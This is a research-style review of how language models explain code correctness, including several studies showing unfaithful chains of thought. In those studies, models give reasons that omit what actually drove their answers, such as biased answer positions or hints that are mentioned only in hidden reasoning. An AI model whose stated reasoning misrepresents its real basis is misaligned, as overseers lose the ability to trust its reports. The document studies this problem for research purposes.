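# Unfaithful and erroneous steps in language models' explanations of code correctness

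## How a verdict on code and its explanation can come apart

When asked about a computer program, a language model usually gives a verdict, such as the value the program returns or whether it is correct, along with an explanation supporting that verdict. The explanation may not be the reason for the verdict, and a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. A model can give the right answer while describing an execution that never happened. It can also describe the execution correctly and then give an answer that contradicts the description.

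### Three questions about a program

Researchers mostly ask models three kinds of question about code. In output prediction, the model sees a program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. In an equivalence task, it sees two programs and must decide whether they always return the same output for the same input. In a correctness task, it sees a program and a description of the intended behavior and must decide whether the program matches the description.

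*CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024), a framework for testing how well models reason about code, formally defines output prediction, correctness and equivalence. A program is a function C from inputs to outputs, and a specification is a function S of the same kind. A model succeeds at output prediction on input i if its answer equals C(i). The program is correct if C(i) = S(i) for every input i that it accepts, and a second program C′ is equivalent to it if C′(i) = C(i) for every such i. Running the code once settles an output prediction. For equivalence and correctness, one run can refute a "yes", but no finite set of runs can confirm it when the inputs are unlimited. Liu and colleagues could not check every input to see whether rewritten programs still behaved like the originals, so they used each program's test suite instead. A verifier, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about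 code, can sometimes confirm a "yes" for all inputs.

Strong models now predict most program outputs correctly, at least for short programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the thirteen models Liu and colleagues tested, correctly predicted 95.9% of outputs across 1,450 Python programs. Predicting a program's state, meaning the values of its variables at some point during execution, seems harder. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest setting scored 93.0% on final outputs for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones, but below 66% on both state-prediction tasks.

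Code is a good place to study explanations because an explanation of a program consists largely of small claims that a machine can check, such as "the loop runs once" or "`total` is 6 after the third item". An explanation of why a poem works or why a firm failed is hard to check line by line. An interpreter can record a program's execution trace, the sequence of executed lines and program states, and anyone can then compare the claims with the trace. Claims about every pass through a loop need a verifier instead. Neither tool can check some claims, such as what the programmer intended, but there are far fewer of these than in most subjects.

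### Four combinations

Take a function that adds the even numbers in a list and returns whether the sum exceeds 5:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total > 5
```

On the list [2, 3, 4], `total` starts at 0, goes to 2, stays at 2 because 3 is odd, and ends at 6. Since 6 exceeds 5, the function returns True. A model's response can go four ways:

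| | Verdict: True (right) | Verdict: False (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **True account of the run** | 2 and 4 are even, they sum to 6, and 6 exceeds 5 | 2 and 4 are even, they sum to 6, so the answer is False |
| **False account of the run** | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and 9 exceeds 5 | Only 2 is even, the total is 2, and 2 does not exceed 5 |

An explanation is valid if every claim it makes about the program is true and its steps lead to the verdict. A valid explanation cannot end in a false verdict, so an explanation in the top right cell is valid only up to the point where the verdict stops following from it. When researchers report right explanations with wrong verdicts, they are counting cases like this.

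Language models sometimes give a correct answer with a wrong explanation, and sometimes the reverse. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict the outputs of functions and explain their predictions. One function joins the first letters of some words and checks whether the result equals a given string. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the joined letters are "aa", so the function returns False. Mistral correctly answered False, but its explanation falsely claimed that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". Another function returns the largest product obtainable from any group of numbers in a list, which for −4, −5 and −4 is 20. GPT-5.2 answered 80, but its explanation correctly gave the product of all three numbers as −80.

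Some milder mismatches come from strict scoring. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) describes a model that followed the right branch of a program and reached the right value but gave it the wrong type (the difference between the number 3 and the text "3"). The scoring counted the prediction as wrong.

### What a yes or no hides

The last line of the toy program returns True for any total above 5, so a total of 9 gives the same verdict as the correct total, 6. Suppose a model's only possible mistake is to add up the wrong selection from the three numbers. Seven of the eight possible selections, counting the empty one, are wrong, but two of those seven, 3 + 4 and 2 + 3 + 4, still give True. If the function returned `total` itself, all seven would give a wrong number, and comparing the model's answer with the interpreter's output would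 catch every one. A model that ignored the program and guessed at random would also be right half the time on a yes/no question, but would very seldom guess 6.

Verdicts on correctness and equivalence are nearly always yes or no, so a right verdict is usually weaker evidence of a valid explanation than a right output prediction. But a model can also predict the exact output through faulty reasoning. For example, if a function adds only the even numbers in a list, a model that wrongly adds every number still gets the right total, 6, for [2, 4].

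### True of the program, or true of the model

The discussion so far concerns whether an explanation describes the program correctly. A separate question is whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the model's verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

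An explanation can be valid without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found features that work like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") running alongside features for calculating the sum. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the correct answer, 95, but the explanation leaves out the lookup.

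The reverse also happens, at least in principle. If a model really does overlook the `if` line in the toy program, adds all three numbers and reports a total of 9, its explanation is invalid and faithful. Barez and colleagues allow for this: sound reasoning is not a strict requirement of a faithful account, they write, because a model can itself reason badly. (A few lines later they call all four of their criteria for faithfulness jointly necessary, soundness included, which is hard to square with the concession.)

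The response containing the 9 is equally consistent with another explanation. The model may have settled on True by some other route, then made the slip while composing an account to fit that verdict. The text would be the same in either case. Occasionally, though, the text does show that the written steps didn't produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to get the perimeter without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have led to a different perimeter, so the 13 must have come from something outside them.

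Validity and faithfulness therefore need different evidence. Researchers can test validity by running the program, comparing claimed states with a recorded trace, having an expert read the explanation, or submitting it to a verifier. Except in revealing cases like the triangle, these checks provide almost no evidence about faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the program, the prompt or the reasoning text and see whether the verdict changes, or examine the computation inside the model. Even these methods are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody observes the decision process directly, that the available tests rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

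The literature does not always separate faithfulness from validity. In Shen, Wang and colleagues' *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), two experts used signs in the text to label more than 1,000 pieces of model reasoning on logic, mathematics, factual and biology questions as faithful or unfaithful. About 58% of the "unfaithful" labels went to reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which is closer to invalidity, though the paper rightly argues that a reasoning error does not imply unfaithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination often uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's output and the user's input. A model that misdescribes a loop is unfaithful to the code in that sense, but in this report's terms its explanation is invalid and may or may not be faithful.

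### Where the question came from

Worries about faithfulness arose outside code, from work on chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its verdict. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position, but contained detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

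Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its final answer. They cut the reasoning short, or planted a mistake in it, and checked whether the answer changed. They also compared answers given with the full chain to answers given without it. The two differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The same model's answers therefore depended heavily on its written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others, and these results don't show how much they would depend on it for questions about programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present their study of output prediction as an extension of Turpin's finding to code, although their experts judged validity rather than faithfulness.

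### Which text the reader sees

A model generates each piece of text based on what precedes it, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. Most of the responses that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print give the answer first and the reasons after it. A chain of thought that precedes the verdict can influence it, but Lanham and colleagues stress that it does not necessarily do so.

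Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, add a complication because users often cannot read the chain. OpenAI describes its models as using internal reasoning tokens before they produce a response. Google's developer page *Gemini thinking* explains that the models return only the final output by default and that developers can switch on "thought summaries". Anthropic's equivalent page, *Thinking*, explains that the readable text is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On the newest Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off by default. The explanation beneath a verdict on someone's code may therefore be an account written after the model has done its reasoning in text the user cannot see.

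Models with downloadable weights expose their full chain of thought, so researchers can compare it with the visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not. This rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Only the visible answer mentioned the hint in 0.5% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "professor" or "pattern", a crude method that is more likely to produce accidental matches in long chains. Still, the gap is too large and too one-sided for keyword matching alone to explain. The questions covered general knowledge and science, not code.

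Access to the raw chain of thought would not establish how a model reached its verdict either. When introducing its tests with hints, Anthropic says there is no specific reason why a reported chain of thought must reflect the model's true reasoning.

### A share of what?

Published figures on flawed explanations use at least three different denominators, which are easy to confuse. The first figure is the share of right verdicts that have a flawed explanation. The second is the share of all verdicts that are right but have a flawed explanation, which equals the first figure multiplied by the model's accuracy. The third is the share of wrong verdicts that have a flawed explanation, which can't be calculated from the other two.

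Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results show how far the first two rates can diverge. Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, was right 38.6% of the time, and experts found flawed reasoning behind 55.1% of those right predictions, or about 21% of all its predictions. Qwen2.5-Coder was right 62.6% of the time, with flawed reasoning behind 10.3% of its right predictions, or about 6% of all its predictions. The abstract reports flawed reasoning "in between 10% and 50% of cases", but these percentages cover only right predictions. The experts didn't label explanations of wrong predictions, so the third rate cannot be calculated from the study.

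Shen and colleagues report counts for all four combinations of answer and reasoning, though they label the reasoning for faithfulness rather than validity: 605 right and faithful, 185 right and unfaithful, 189 wrong and faithful, and 204 wrong and unfaithful. The reasoning was therefore unfaithful for 23% of right answers, 52% of wrong answers, and 33% of all answers. Shen and colleagues say the three combinations other than "right and faithful" make up nearly 40% of the total, but their counts give 49%.

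Some studies filter their samples before measuring faithfulness, which changes the denominator of any rate they report. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows what it calls standard practice and keeps only samples with correct final answers, to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. Young kept only wrong answers that followed a hint. The responses behind his 55.4% would be roughly 17% of the 35,000 or so he started from.

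Which rate matters depends on what the reader needs it for. The first matters to a programmer who has already run the tests and knows the verdict is right. The second matters to someone about to rely on a model without checking, as does the plain error rate. The third matters to anyone hoping to use explanations to catch wrong verdicts, and it gets harder to measure as models improve because they give fewer wrong verdicts. On the 479 programs in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's main benchmark, GPT-5.2 failed on 2.5%, or about a dozen, and Gemini 3 failed on none.

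## Experts reading the explanations behind predicted outputs

An interpreter can check a predicted output automatically, but the most direct way to check the explanation that comes with it is to have someone who knows the programming language read it. Three groups of researchers have done this for output prediction, one of which read about 1,400 explanations. The groups chose different explanations to read, and that choice determines which of the four combinations of correct or incorrect output and valid or invalid explanation their results can describe.

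### Explanations behind right predictions

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska wanted to know how often a model reaches the right output by luck, so their experts read only the explanations behind right predictions. The 479 programs are solutions that people submitted to the practice site LeetCode, taken from *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Each model received a program and an unfinished line such as `assert f([1, 2, 3]) == ???`, and had to fill in the output and explain its prediction. After a wrong answer, it was told that the prediction was incorrect and could try again, for up to five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral had only one attempt because they do not support a longer exchange. The experts labelled every explanation of a right prediction three times, without knowing which model had written it.

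The paper's first version covered six models with at most 8 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The revised version adds three stronger models and gives somewhat different figures for the original six:

| Model | Flawed explanations, as a share of right predictions | The same share in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| CodeGemma | 44.7% | about 50% |
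| GraniteCode | 43.1% | 42.3% |
| SemCoder | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 0.2% | not tested |

Llama 3.2 made correct predictions for about 185 programs, and the experts found flawed reasoning behind about 102 of those predictions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they found flawed reasoning behind about 31 of 300 correct predictions. These totals include predictions that a model got right only after being told that an earlier answer was wrong.

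Among the small models, accuracy is a poor guide to explanation quality. In the first version, Llama 3.2 predicted more outputs correctly than GraniteCode (41% against 34%) but had a much higher share of flawed explanations (61% against 42%). SemCoder's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-Coder's, but its share of flawed explanations was only slightly higher. SemCoder's developers trained it to simulate execution in words, which may be why its explanations are sound when its answers are correct.

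### What the experts accepted as sound

CodeGemma received another version of the acronym function that Mistral explained wrongly:

```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

Given the same input ("an", "apple" and "a"), CodeGemma correctly answered False. According to its explanation, the acronym is "an apple", the string is "a", the first letter of each word is "a", "but" the first letter of the string is "a", so the function returns False. Both claims about first letters are true, but they agree with each other, so the "but" makes no sense and the claims don't support the conclusion. The explanation never joins the letters, which is the only step that matters here. The experts rightly labelled it flawed.

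Other labels are more lenient. GraniteCode first answered True for the same function and input. After being told that this was incorrect, it answered False because, it said, the first letters of the words are "an", when they are actually "aa". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give this response as an example of a correct prediction with sound reasoning.

They do the same with Llama 3.2's response about a function that counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1–3 and 5–8, of which there are seven. Llama answered 8 on its first attempt and 7 on its second, but its second explanation listed only 1 and 2 for the first range and 5, 6, 7 and 8 for the second, which makes six. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present SemCoder's response to a third function as sound on the first attempt, but it opens with a wrong description of what the function computes in general, though the step-by-step trace that follows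 is right.

Three of the four responses that the paper's appendix presents as sound contain a false statement or a count that doesn't add up. The experts seem to have accepted explanations with roughly the right structure despite errors of detail. A stricter standard that rejected any explanation with a false claim about the program would give higher shares of invalid explanations than those in the table, at least for the weaker models. The size of the increase is unknown, since four illustrations are not a representative sample.

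### One program in 479

For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 0.2% is one program each. That is an impressive result, but one case is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 1%, about one in twenty samples of 479 independent programs would still contain at most one flawed explanation.

The programs are not independent either, because they solve only 85 different problems, according to *LiveCodeBench*, with an average of between five and six solutions per problem. A model that understands one solution will probably understand the others. The benchmark also excludes programs with heavy arithmetic or many execution steps, so that the rest would be reasonable to work through by hand.

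Contamination is another worry, because the programs and problems were public before most of these models existed, and a model trained on them could recall an output instead of working it out. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska acknowledge the risk but argue that most of their models predate the benchmark. The dates in their reference list don't support this. Only Mistral's entry is older than 2024, the year LiveCodeBench appeared, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out at the end of 2025. Contamination would inflate accuracy, but its effect on the flawed share is less clear, because a model that recalls the output still has to write an explanation. It might write a poor one, or the known answer might help it avoid mistakes.

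Gemini 3 got every LiveCodeBench program right, but its accuracy was lower on harder programs. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 78.4% of outputs correctly on lower-complexity problems and 44.4% on higher-complexity ones, which all came from real software projects. Nobody has labelled the explanations behind its correct predictions in that study, so the 0.2% applies to short contest programs and may not hold for other programs.

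### Where the traces of reasoning models go wrong

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, took the opposite approach and read only explanations that ended in a wrong output. They tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and 263 were medium or hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases (empty lists, huge numbers, very long strings) and two invalid inputs that the models were supposed to recognize as invalid, for a total of 5,124 predictions per model.

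The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. They failed nearly twice as often on edge cases as on regular inputs. Three of the researchers read each failed trace independently and recorded two things, the statement at which the model's account first departed from the real execution and the overall reason for the failure. Three other members of the team reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They then sorted the failures into nine categories. The shares below cover 1,400 failures on regular and edge-case inputs:

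| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 47.9% | 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 worked out as 9 |
| Indexing | 9.1% | `range(-11, 0, -1)` read as eleven values, when it yields none |
| Misreported final output | 8.3% | "aaayyyaba" reached, "aaayyyaab" reported |
| Skipped statements | 8.1% | no update of a value inside a loop |
| Missing checks of facts or logic | 7.1% | 2639 taken for a prime number |
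| Misread input | 6.9% | wrong length for an input string |
| Control flow | 6.4% | two different characters recorded as equal |
| Built-in functions | 3.9% | wrong result for an MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 2.4% | invented numbers in place of the later items of a list |

(The paper's text ranks control flow second, but its own counts put it seventh.)

The computation category includes errors in arithmetic, binary conversion, rounding and counting. In one case, Gemini counted 48 a's and 48 b's in a list that had 50 of each. An interpreter never makes these errors. In about half of all failures, the model's explanation first went wrong at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update, rather than at a loop or a condition.

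This helps to explain why Abdollahi and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the programs on which models failed had a lower average cyclomatic complexity than those on which they succeeded (2.78 against 4.10). Cyclomatic complexity measures how many independent paths run through the code. If most errors are slips in handling values, a three-line function with an enormous input number can be harder to simulate than a long function with many branches and small numbers.

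### Right simulation, wrong output

The misreported outputs are the clearest cases of a correct explanation followed by a wrong output. In the table's example, Gemini followed a string-building program correctly through every intermediate step and arrived at the characters of "aaayyyaba", but then reported "aaayyyaab", with the last two letters swapped. Abdollahi and colleagues put 116 failures in this category, out of about 17,000 predictions that the four models made on regular and edge-case inputs, or roughly one in 150.

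The category accounts for 13% of Gemini's failures (41 cases) and 5% of Claude's (20 cases). It is also much more common on some inputs than others, with 49 of the 116 cases coming from edge cases in HumanEval+. Many of those inputs are repetitive strings, such as a pair of brackets written a hundred times, and some of the outputs are presumably just as long and repetitive. Such strings are difficult to copy correctly even when every step that produced them was right. The researchers suggest that models often reason correctly on the shorter HumanEval+ programs but then fail to present the result, while on LiveCodeBench the errors occur deeper in the reasoning.

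The line between simulating a program and reporting its output isn't always clear. Gemini made its mistake while joining the characters. If the program itself ends by joining them, Gemini got the last step of the execution wrong, and the failure should be counted as a computation error. Some of the 116 may be similarly borderline.

Types cause a similar problem. The wrong-type failure from the real-world study involved a function from the machine-learning library scikit-learn that checks whether a setting is on and, if it is not, returns one of its inputs unchanged. A version of CWM, a model that Meta trained on code, found that the setting was off and took the right branch, but answered with the number 0 instead of the text "0". A person reading the explanation would say that the model understood the function, but in a real program the wrong type could cause a crash.

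A mismatch between the explanation and the answer means something different when the answer comes first. For example, GPT-5.2 gave its wrong answer about the largest product before it did the correct arithmetic. In the failures that Abdollahi and colleagues read, the models traced the execution first, then made a mistake when deriving the answer from the trace.

### Giving the model the right number

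Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether computation errors caused the wrong outputs. For each of 439 failures from that category, they wrote a short piece of Python for the calculation the model had got wrong, ran it, and gave the model the right result along with the correct part of its own reasoning. The model then continued from there to a new answer.

The correction reduced the number of wrong outputs from 439 to 181, a drop of about 58%. All four models improved by similar amounts. The models did not call any tool, although the paper describes this as tool-augmented reasoning. People had already found the error, worked out which calculation would repair it and run that calculation. A model working alone would have to notice that it needed help at that point, which is harder, and the 58% drop is weak evidence of how well models would do that.

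In the remaining 41%, the models had the right number and still got the output wrong. Some didn't use the number, some had also misread a loop or a branch, and others made new mistakes while working out the second answer. A label such as "computation error" therefore often describes only one of several faults, and correcting that fault is not enough to fix the output.

Some of the 258 repaired outputs might have come right with a simple request to try again. Abdollahi and colleagues compared the new answers with the original wrong ones, not with a second attempt made without the corrected number. Second attempts help by themselves. In the first version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, about 15% of GraniteCode's right predictions had sound reasoning only after the model was told that its previous answer was incorrect.

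### Failures on code from real projects

The programs in both studies are short and self-contained. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* introduces RE2-Bench, which mixes programs like these with functions from mature Python projects that call several other functions and can take complicated objects as inputs. The models correctly predicted an average of 72.3% of outputs for the simpler problems and 36.1% for the harder ones across ten model settings.

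For the paper's first version, the team read 300 failures and described 18 categories of error. Half of the failures came from output prediction and half from the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output. Before reading them, the team sorted the failures by properties of the programs, and one failure could fall into several groups. For example, a failure on a program with many compound conditions went into a group called "conditional statements", whether or not the model had misread a condition. The group totals therefore describe the programs on which models fail. Only the narrower categories, such as incomplete reasoning about a condition or losing track of a loop, come from reading the explanations.

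One example is a function from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. It returns "nan" (not a number) if its first input is infinite, its second input is infinite, or either of them is nan. In the paper's first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the inputs infinity and 0. It correctly wrote that the first input is infinite, that the second is not, and that neither is nan. It then concluded that the whole condition is false, although an "or" condition is true if any part of it is true. The model therefore skipped the right branch, found no other statement that returns a value, and answered None. In the revised version, Gemini 3 Pro made a different error on the same function. It treated a nan value as finite, didn't check the rest of the condition, and also answered None.

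In another case Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out how many times a loop would run but got one variable's value wrong in the first pass. The error spread to a second variable, and the model predicted that the program would stop with an error message. These failures look like the ones Abdollahi and colleagues describe, in which one early value is wrong and the steps after it are reasonable.

The reverse task adds a kind of failure that a programmer might find especially misleading, in which the explanation includes a verification step that is itself wrong. After proposing an input, o4-mini checked it by simulating the program. It ran the loop one time too many, got the output it was looking for, and declared that the result matched. The function actually returns a different value.

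In this study, models failed more often on more complex code by every complexity measure the team used, while Abdollahi and colleagues found that failures came from simpler code. Both results can hold if the effect of complexity depends on the range of programs tested. Abdollahi and colleagues compared short programs with each other, where failure depends mostly on the input values, while RE2-Bench ranges from toy functions to code with chains of calls across classes.

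### Which explanations nobody read

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experts read no explanations of wrong verdicts, so they could not count how many of those explanations were right. The other two teams read only failures. In those, the model's account of the run is largely true where it misreported the output or gave the wrong type, and false in the rest. No study of output prediction has read a random sample of everything a model produced and counted all four combinations of right or wrong explanation with right or wrong output. *Beyond True or False* (2026) has done so for a related task involving security vulnerabilities. In a hand-checked set of 400, it counts 14 cases of correct reasoning with a wrong label and calls them rare.

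The results of one study also cannot supply what another lacks. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested none of the models that Abdollahi and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 appears in both the LiveCodeBench and the RE2-Bench results, but it had no failures to read on LiveCodeBench, and nobody read its successes on RE2-Bench.

The four models Abdollahi and colleagues tested made more than 15,000 correct predictions on regular and edge-case inputs, but no one read the explanations behind them. If only 1% of those explanations contained a serious mistake, there would be more than 150 flawed explanations, which is more than all the misreported outputs. The real figure is unlikely to be zero, because models make errors that cancel out or don't affect the result.

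### The limits of reading

Human readers can judge whether a conclusion follows, which is hard to do by comparing an explanation with a recorded execution. Most of what CodeGemma wrote about the acronym function is true of the program, but its conclusion does not follow. Readers can also discover kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, and all of the categories above that describe errors in reasoning were found this way.

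But the readers in these studies were not neutral. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska hid the name of the model, but every explanation came with a right answer, and a reader who knows the answer is right may be more willing to overlook a missing point or a wrong letter. Abdollahi and colleagues began with the hypothesis that wrong outputs reflect flawed reasoning. A reader who knows an output is wrong is likely to keep looking until they find a mistake, and then to blame the first one they find. In that study, 41% of the failures went uncorrected, which suggests that the first mistake found is not always the one that caused the failure.

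Experts also disagree with one another. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), which covers model reasoning in tasks such as code generation and bug detection, three experts labelled each piece of reasoning independently. Before any discussion, the researchers measured the experts' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Settling disagreements by discussion, as Abdollahi and colleagues also did, gives every explanation a single label but hides how many labels were close calls. The label for GraniteCode's "an" in place of "aa" was probably a close call.

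Reading is slow as well. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ran their models on a second benchmark, CRUXEval, and did not label any of those explanations, because it has 800 programs and the effort would have been too great. (They did use it to test whether rewriting a program without changing its behaviour alters the predictions.)

Finally, the text that experts read may not contain the reasoning that produced the output. Abdollahi and colleagues asked the models to write out how they reached each output, but three of the four belong to companies that do not normally return the raw chain of thought. Even a full account does not establish what determined the verdict. GraniteCode changed its answer from True to False just after it was told that True was incorrect, and since the function returns only True or False, that feedback left only one possible answer. An expert can see that the letters in the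 explanation are wrong, but cannot tell from the text whether the model used the letters at all.

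## Comparing claimed program states with real execution

A script can do part of the experts' work by comparing a model's claims about a program's run with an interpreter's record of that run. Researchers do this in two ways. In trace replay, a script checks each step the model wrote before giving the output. With state probes, researchers ask the model about single moments of the run (what is `total` after the second pass? does this branch run?), score the answers against the record, and compare that score with the model's accuracy at predicting outputs.

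A failed replay shows that one explanation is invalid. When a probe fails, the model has given a wrong state in answer to a question, usually in a new conversation where it could not see its earlier prediction. Most of the large benchmarks use probes, whose answers are short and easy to score.

### Replaying a written trace

This function starts from 10, adds odd numbers and subtracts even ones:

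```python
1  def g(nums):
2      total = 10
3      for n in nums:
4          if n % 2 == 0:
5              total -= n
6          else:
7              total += n
8      return total
```

For the input [3, 4, 5], suppose a model writes: "`total` starts at 10. 3 is odd, so `total` becomes 13. 4 is even, so `total` becomes 10. 5 is odd, so `total` becomes 14. The function returns 14." The output is right. A replay script would check the rest like this:

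1. Run the program under a tracer, which notes the line number and the variables each time the interpreter moves to a new line. For [3, 4, 5] the lines run in the order 2, 3, 4, 7, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 7, 3, 8.
2. Pull the claims out of the text. The model makes four claims about `total` (10, 13, 10 and 14) and one about the return value.
3. Match each claim with a moment in the record. "4 is even, so `total` becomes 10" belongs to the moment just after line 5 runs.
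4. Compare the values.
5. Report the earliest claim that differs from the record, and its line.

| Pass | `n` | Line that changes `total` | Recorded `total` | Claimed `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

The script would report line 5 in the second pass, where the recorded value is 9 and the model's is 10. The model then made a second error, 10 + 5 = 14, which cancelled the first, so anyone who checked only the output would have accepted the answer.

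The table contains one wrong value, although the model made two mistakes. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that turns a prose explanation into typed steps and computes each step from the state the model claimed just before it. That kind of check would catch both mistakes, since 13 − 4 isn't 10 and 10 + 5 isn't 14. If the model had made only the first mistake and then added correctly, its totals would have been 13, 10 and 15. Comparing these totals with the recorded execution would show two wrong values, while the step-by-step check would show one wrong step. The number of wrong states is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, and it is safer to report where the explanation first differs from the real execution, as Abdollahi and colleagues did by hand.

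Recording the run is the easy part. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) uses a tracer built on `sys.settrace`, Python's built-in hook for tracers. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen et al., 2025) uses PySnooper, an existing Python tracer, and custom tools built on the standard debuggers for C and Java.

### Where replay goes wrong

Most problems occur in the second and third steps, when the script has to work out what the model claimed and which point in the execution the claim refers to.

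Models skip steps. If the model had written "after 3 and 4, `total` is 9, and adding 5 gives 14", it would have left out the 13 without saying anything false. A script that requires every state would reject this valid explanation, but one that ignores gaps would accept an explanation that skips the only difficult step.

Claims about program state can also be ambiguous about timing. "At line 5, `total` is 13" can be true just before line 5 runs and false just after. Python's trace hook fires before each line, so a script that treats its values as the state after the line would be off by one line throughout and would mark correct claims as errors. Mismatched variable names can cause the same problem. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, found that a model prompted with a few examples put the final value in its trace under `v0`, the name of the returned variable, while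 their script looked for `output`. The model's accuracy was roughly zero by that rule, but 26.5% when they looked up `v0` instead.

Lists and other objects that a program can change in place need more care. After `b = a`, the line `b.append(4)` also changes `a`, so a model that updates only `b` has the state wrong. If the tracer stores the list itself instead of a copy, the record will show the final contents at every step, and true claims about earlier steps will look false. Nye and colleagues' record replaced custom objects with a placeholder. It also turned tuples (fixed sequences of values) into lists because its format has no tuples, so their comparison could not catch a model that confused the two.

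Local variables don't capture all of a program's state. In a loop over ('a', 'b', 'a'), the loop variable holds 'a' on both the first and third passes, and no other local variable distinguishes the two passes. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had to read the position in the loop from the interpreter's internal stack.

A loop summarised in one sentence is the hardest case to check. "The loop adds the odd numbers and subtracts the even ones, leaving 14" is true of `g`, but the only value a script can compare with the real execution is the 14. A model could make the two cancelling errors without writing them down, produce that sentence, and pass the check. For these reasons, researchers who want to replay traces usually make the model write its states in a fixed format, so their results come from more orderly explanations than the ones users see.

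### Right outputs with wrong traces

As early as 2021, Nye and colleagues reported trace accuracy alongside output accuracy. They trained a language model with about 137 billion parameters to write each executed line and the resulting local variables, followed by the program's output. A trace counted as an exact match only if every state and the full order of lines agreed with the record of the real execution. The test set was 212 short Python problems with three inputs each, chosen because their traces were short enough for the model to write in full.

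| Training data | Right output | Exact trace | Right outputs without an exact trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 problems | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| The same, plus about 17,000 programs the model wrote itself | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| The same, after training on contest submissions and single lines of code | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because an exact trace includes the right output. For the model with the least training, nearly three out of four right outputs came from a trace that was wrong somewhere. One wrong value for a variable that never affects the result makes a trace fail exact match, so at most 73% of the traces behind its right outputs were seriously flawed. The gap between output accuracy and process accuracy is much smaller for models that learn from larger collections of traces. Two models trained by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues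 got 78.7% and 79.7% of outputs right, with process accuracies of 75.5% and 76.6%.

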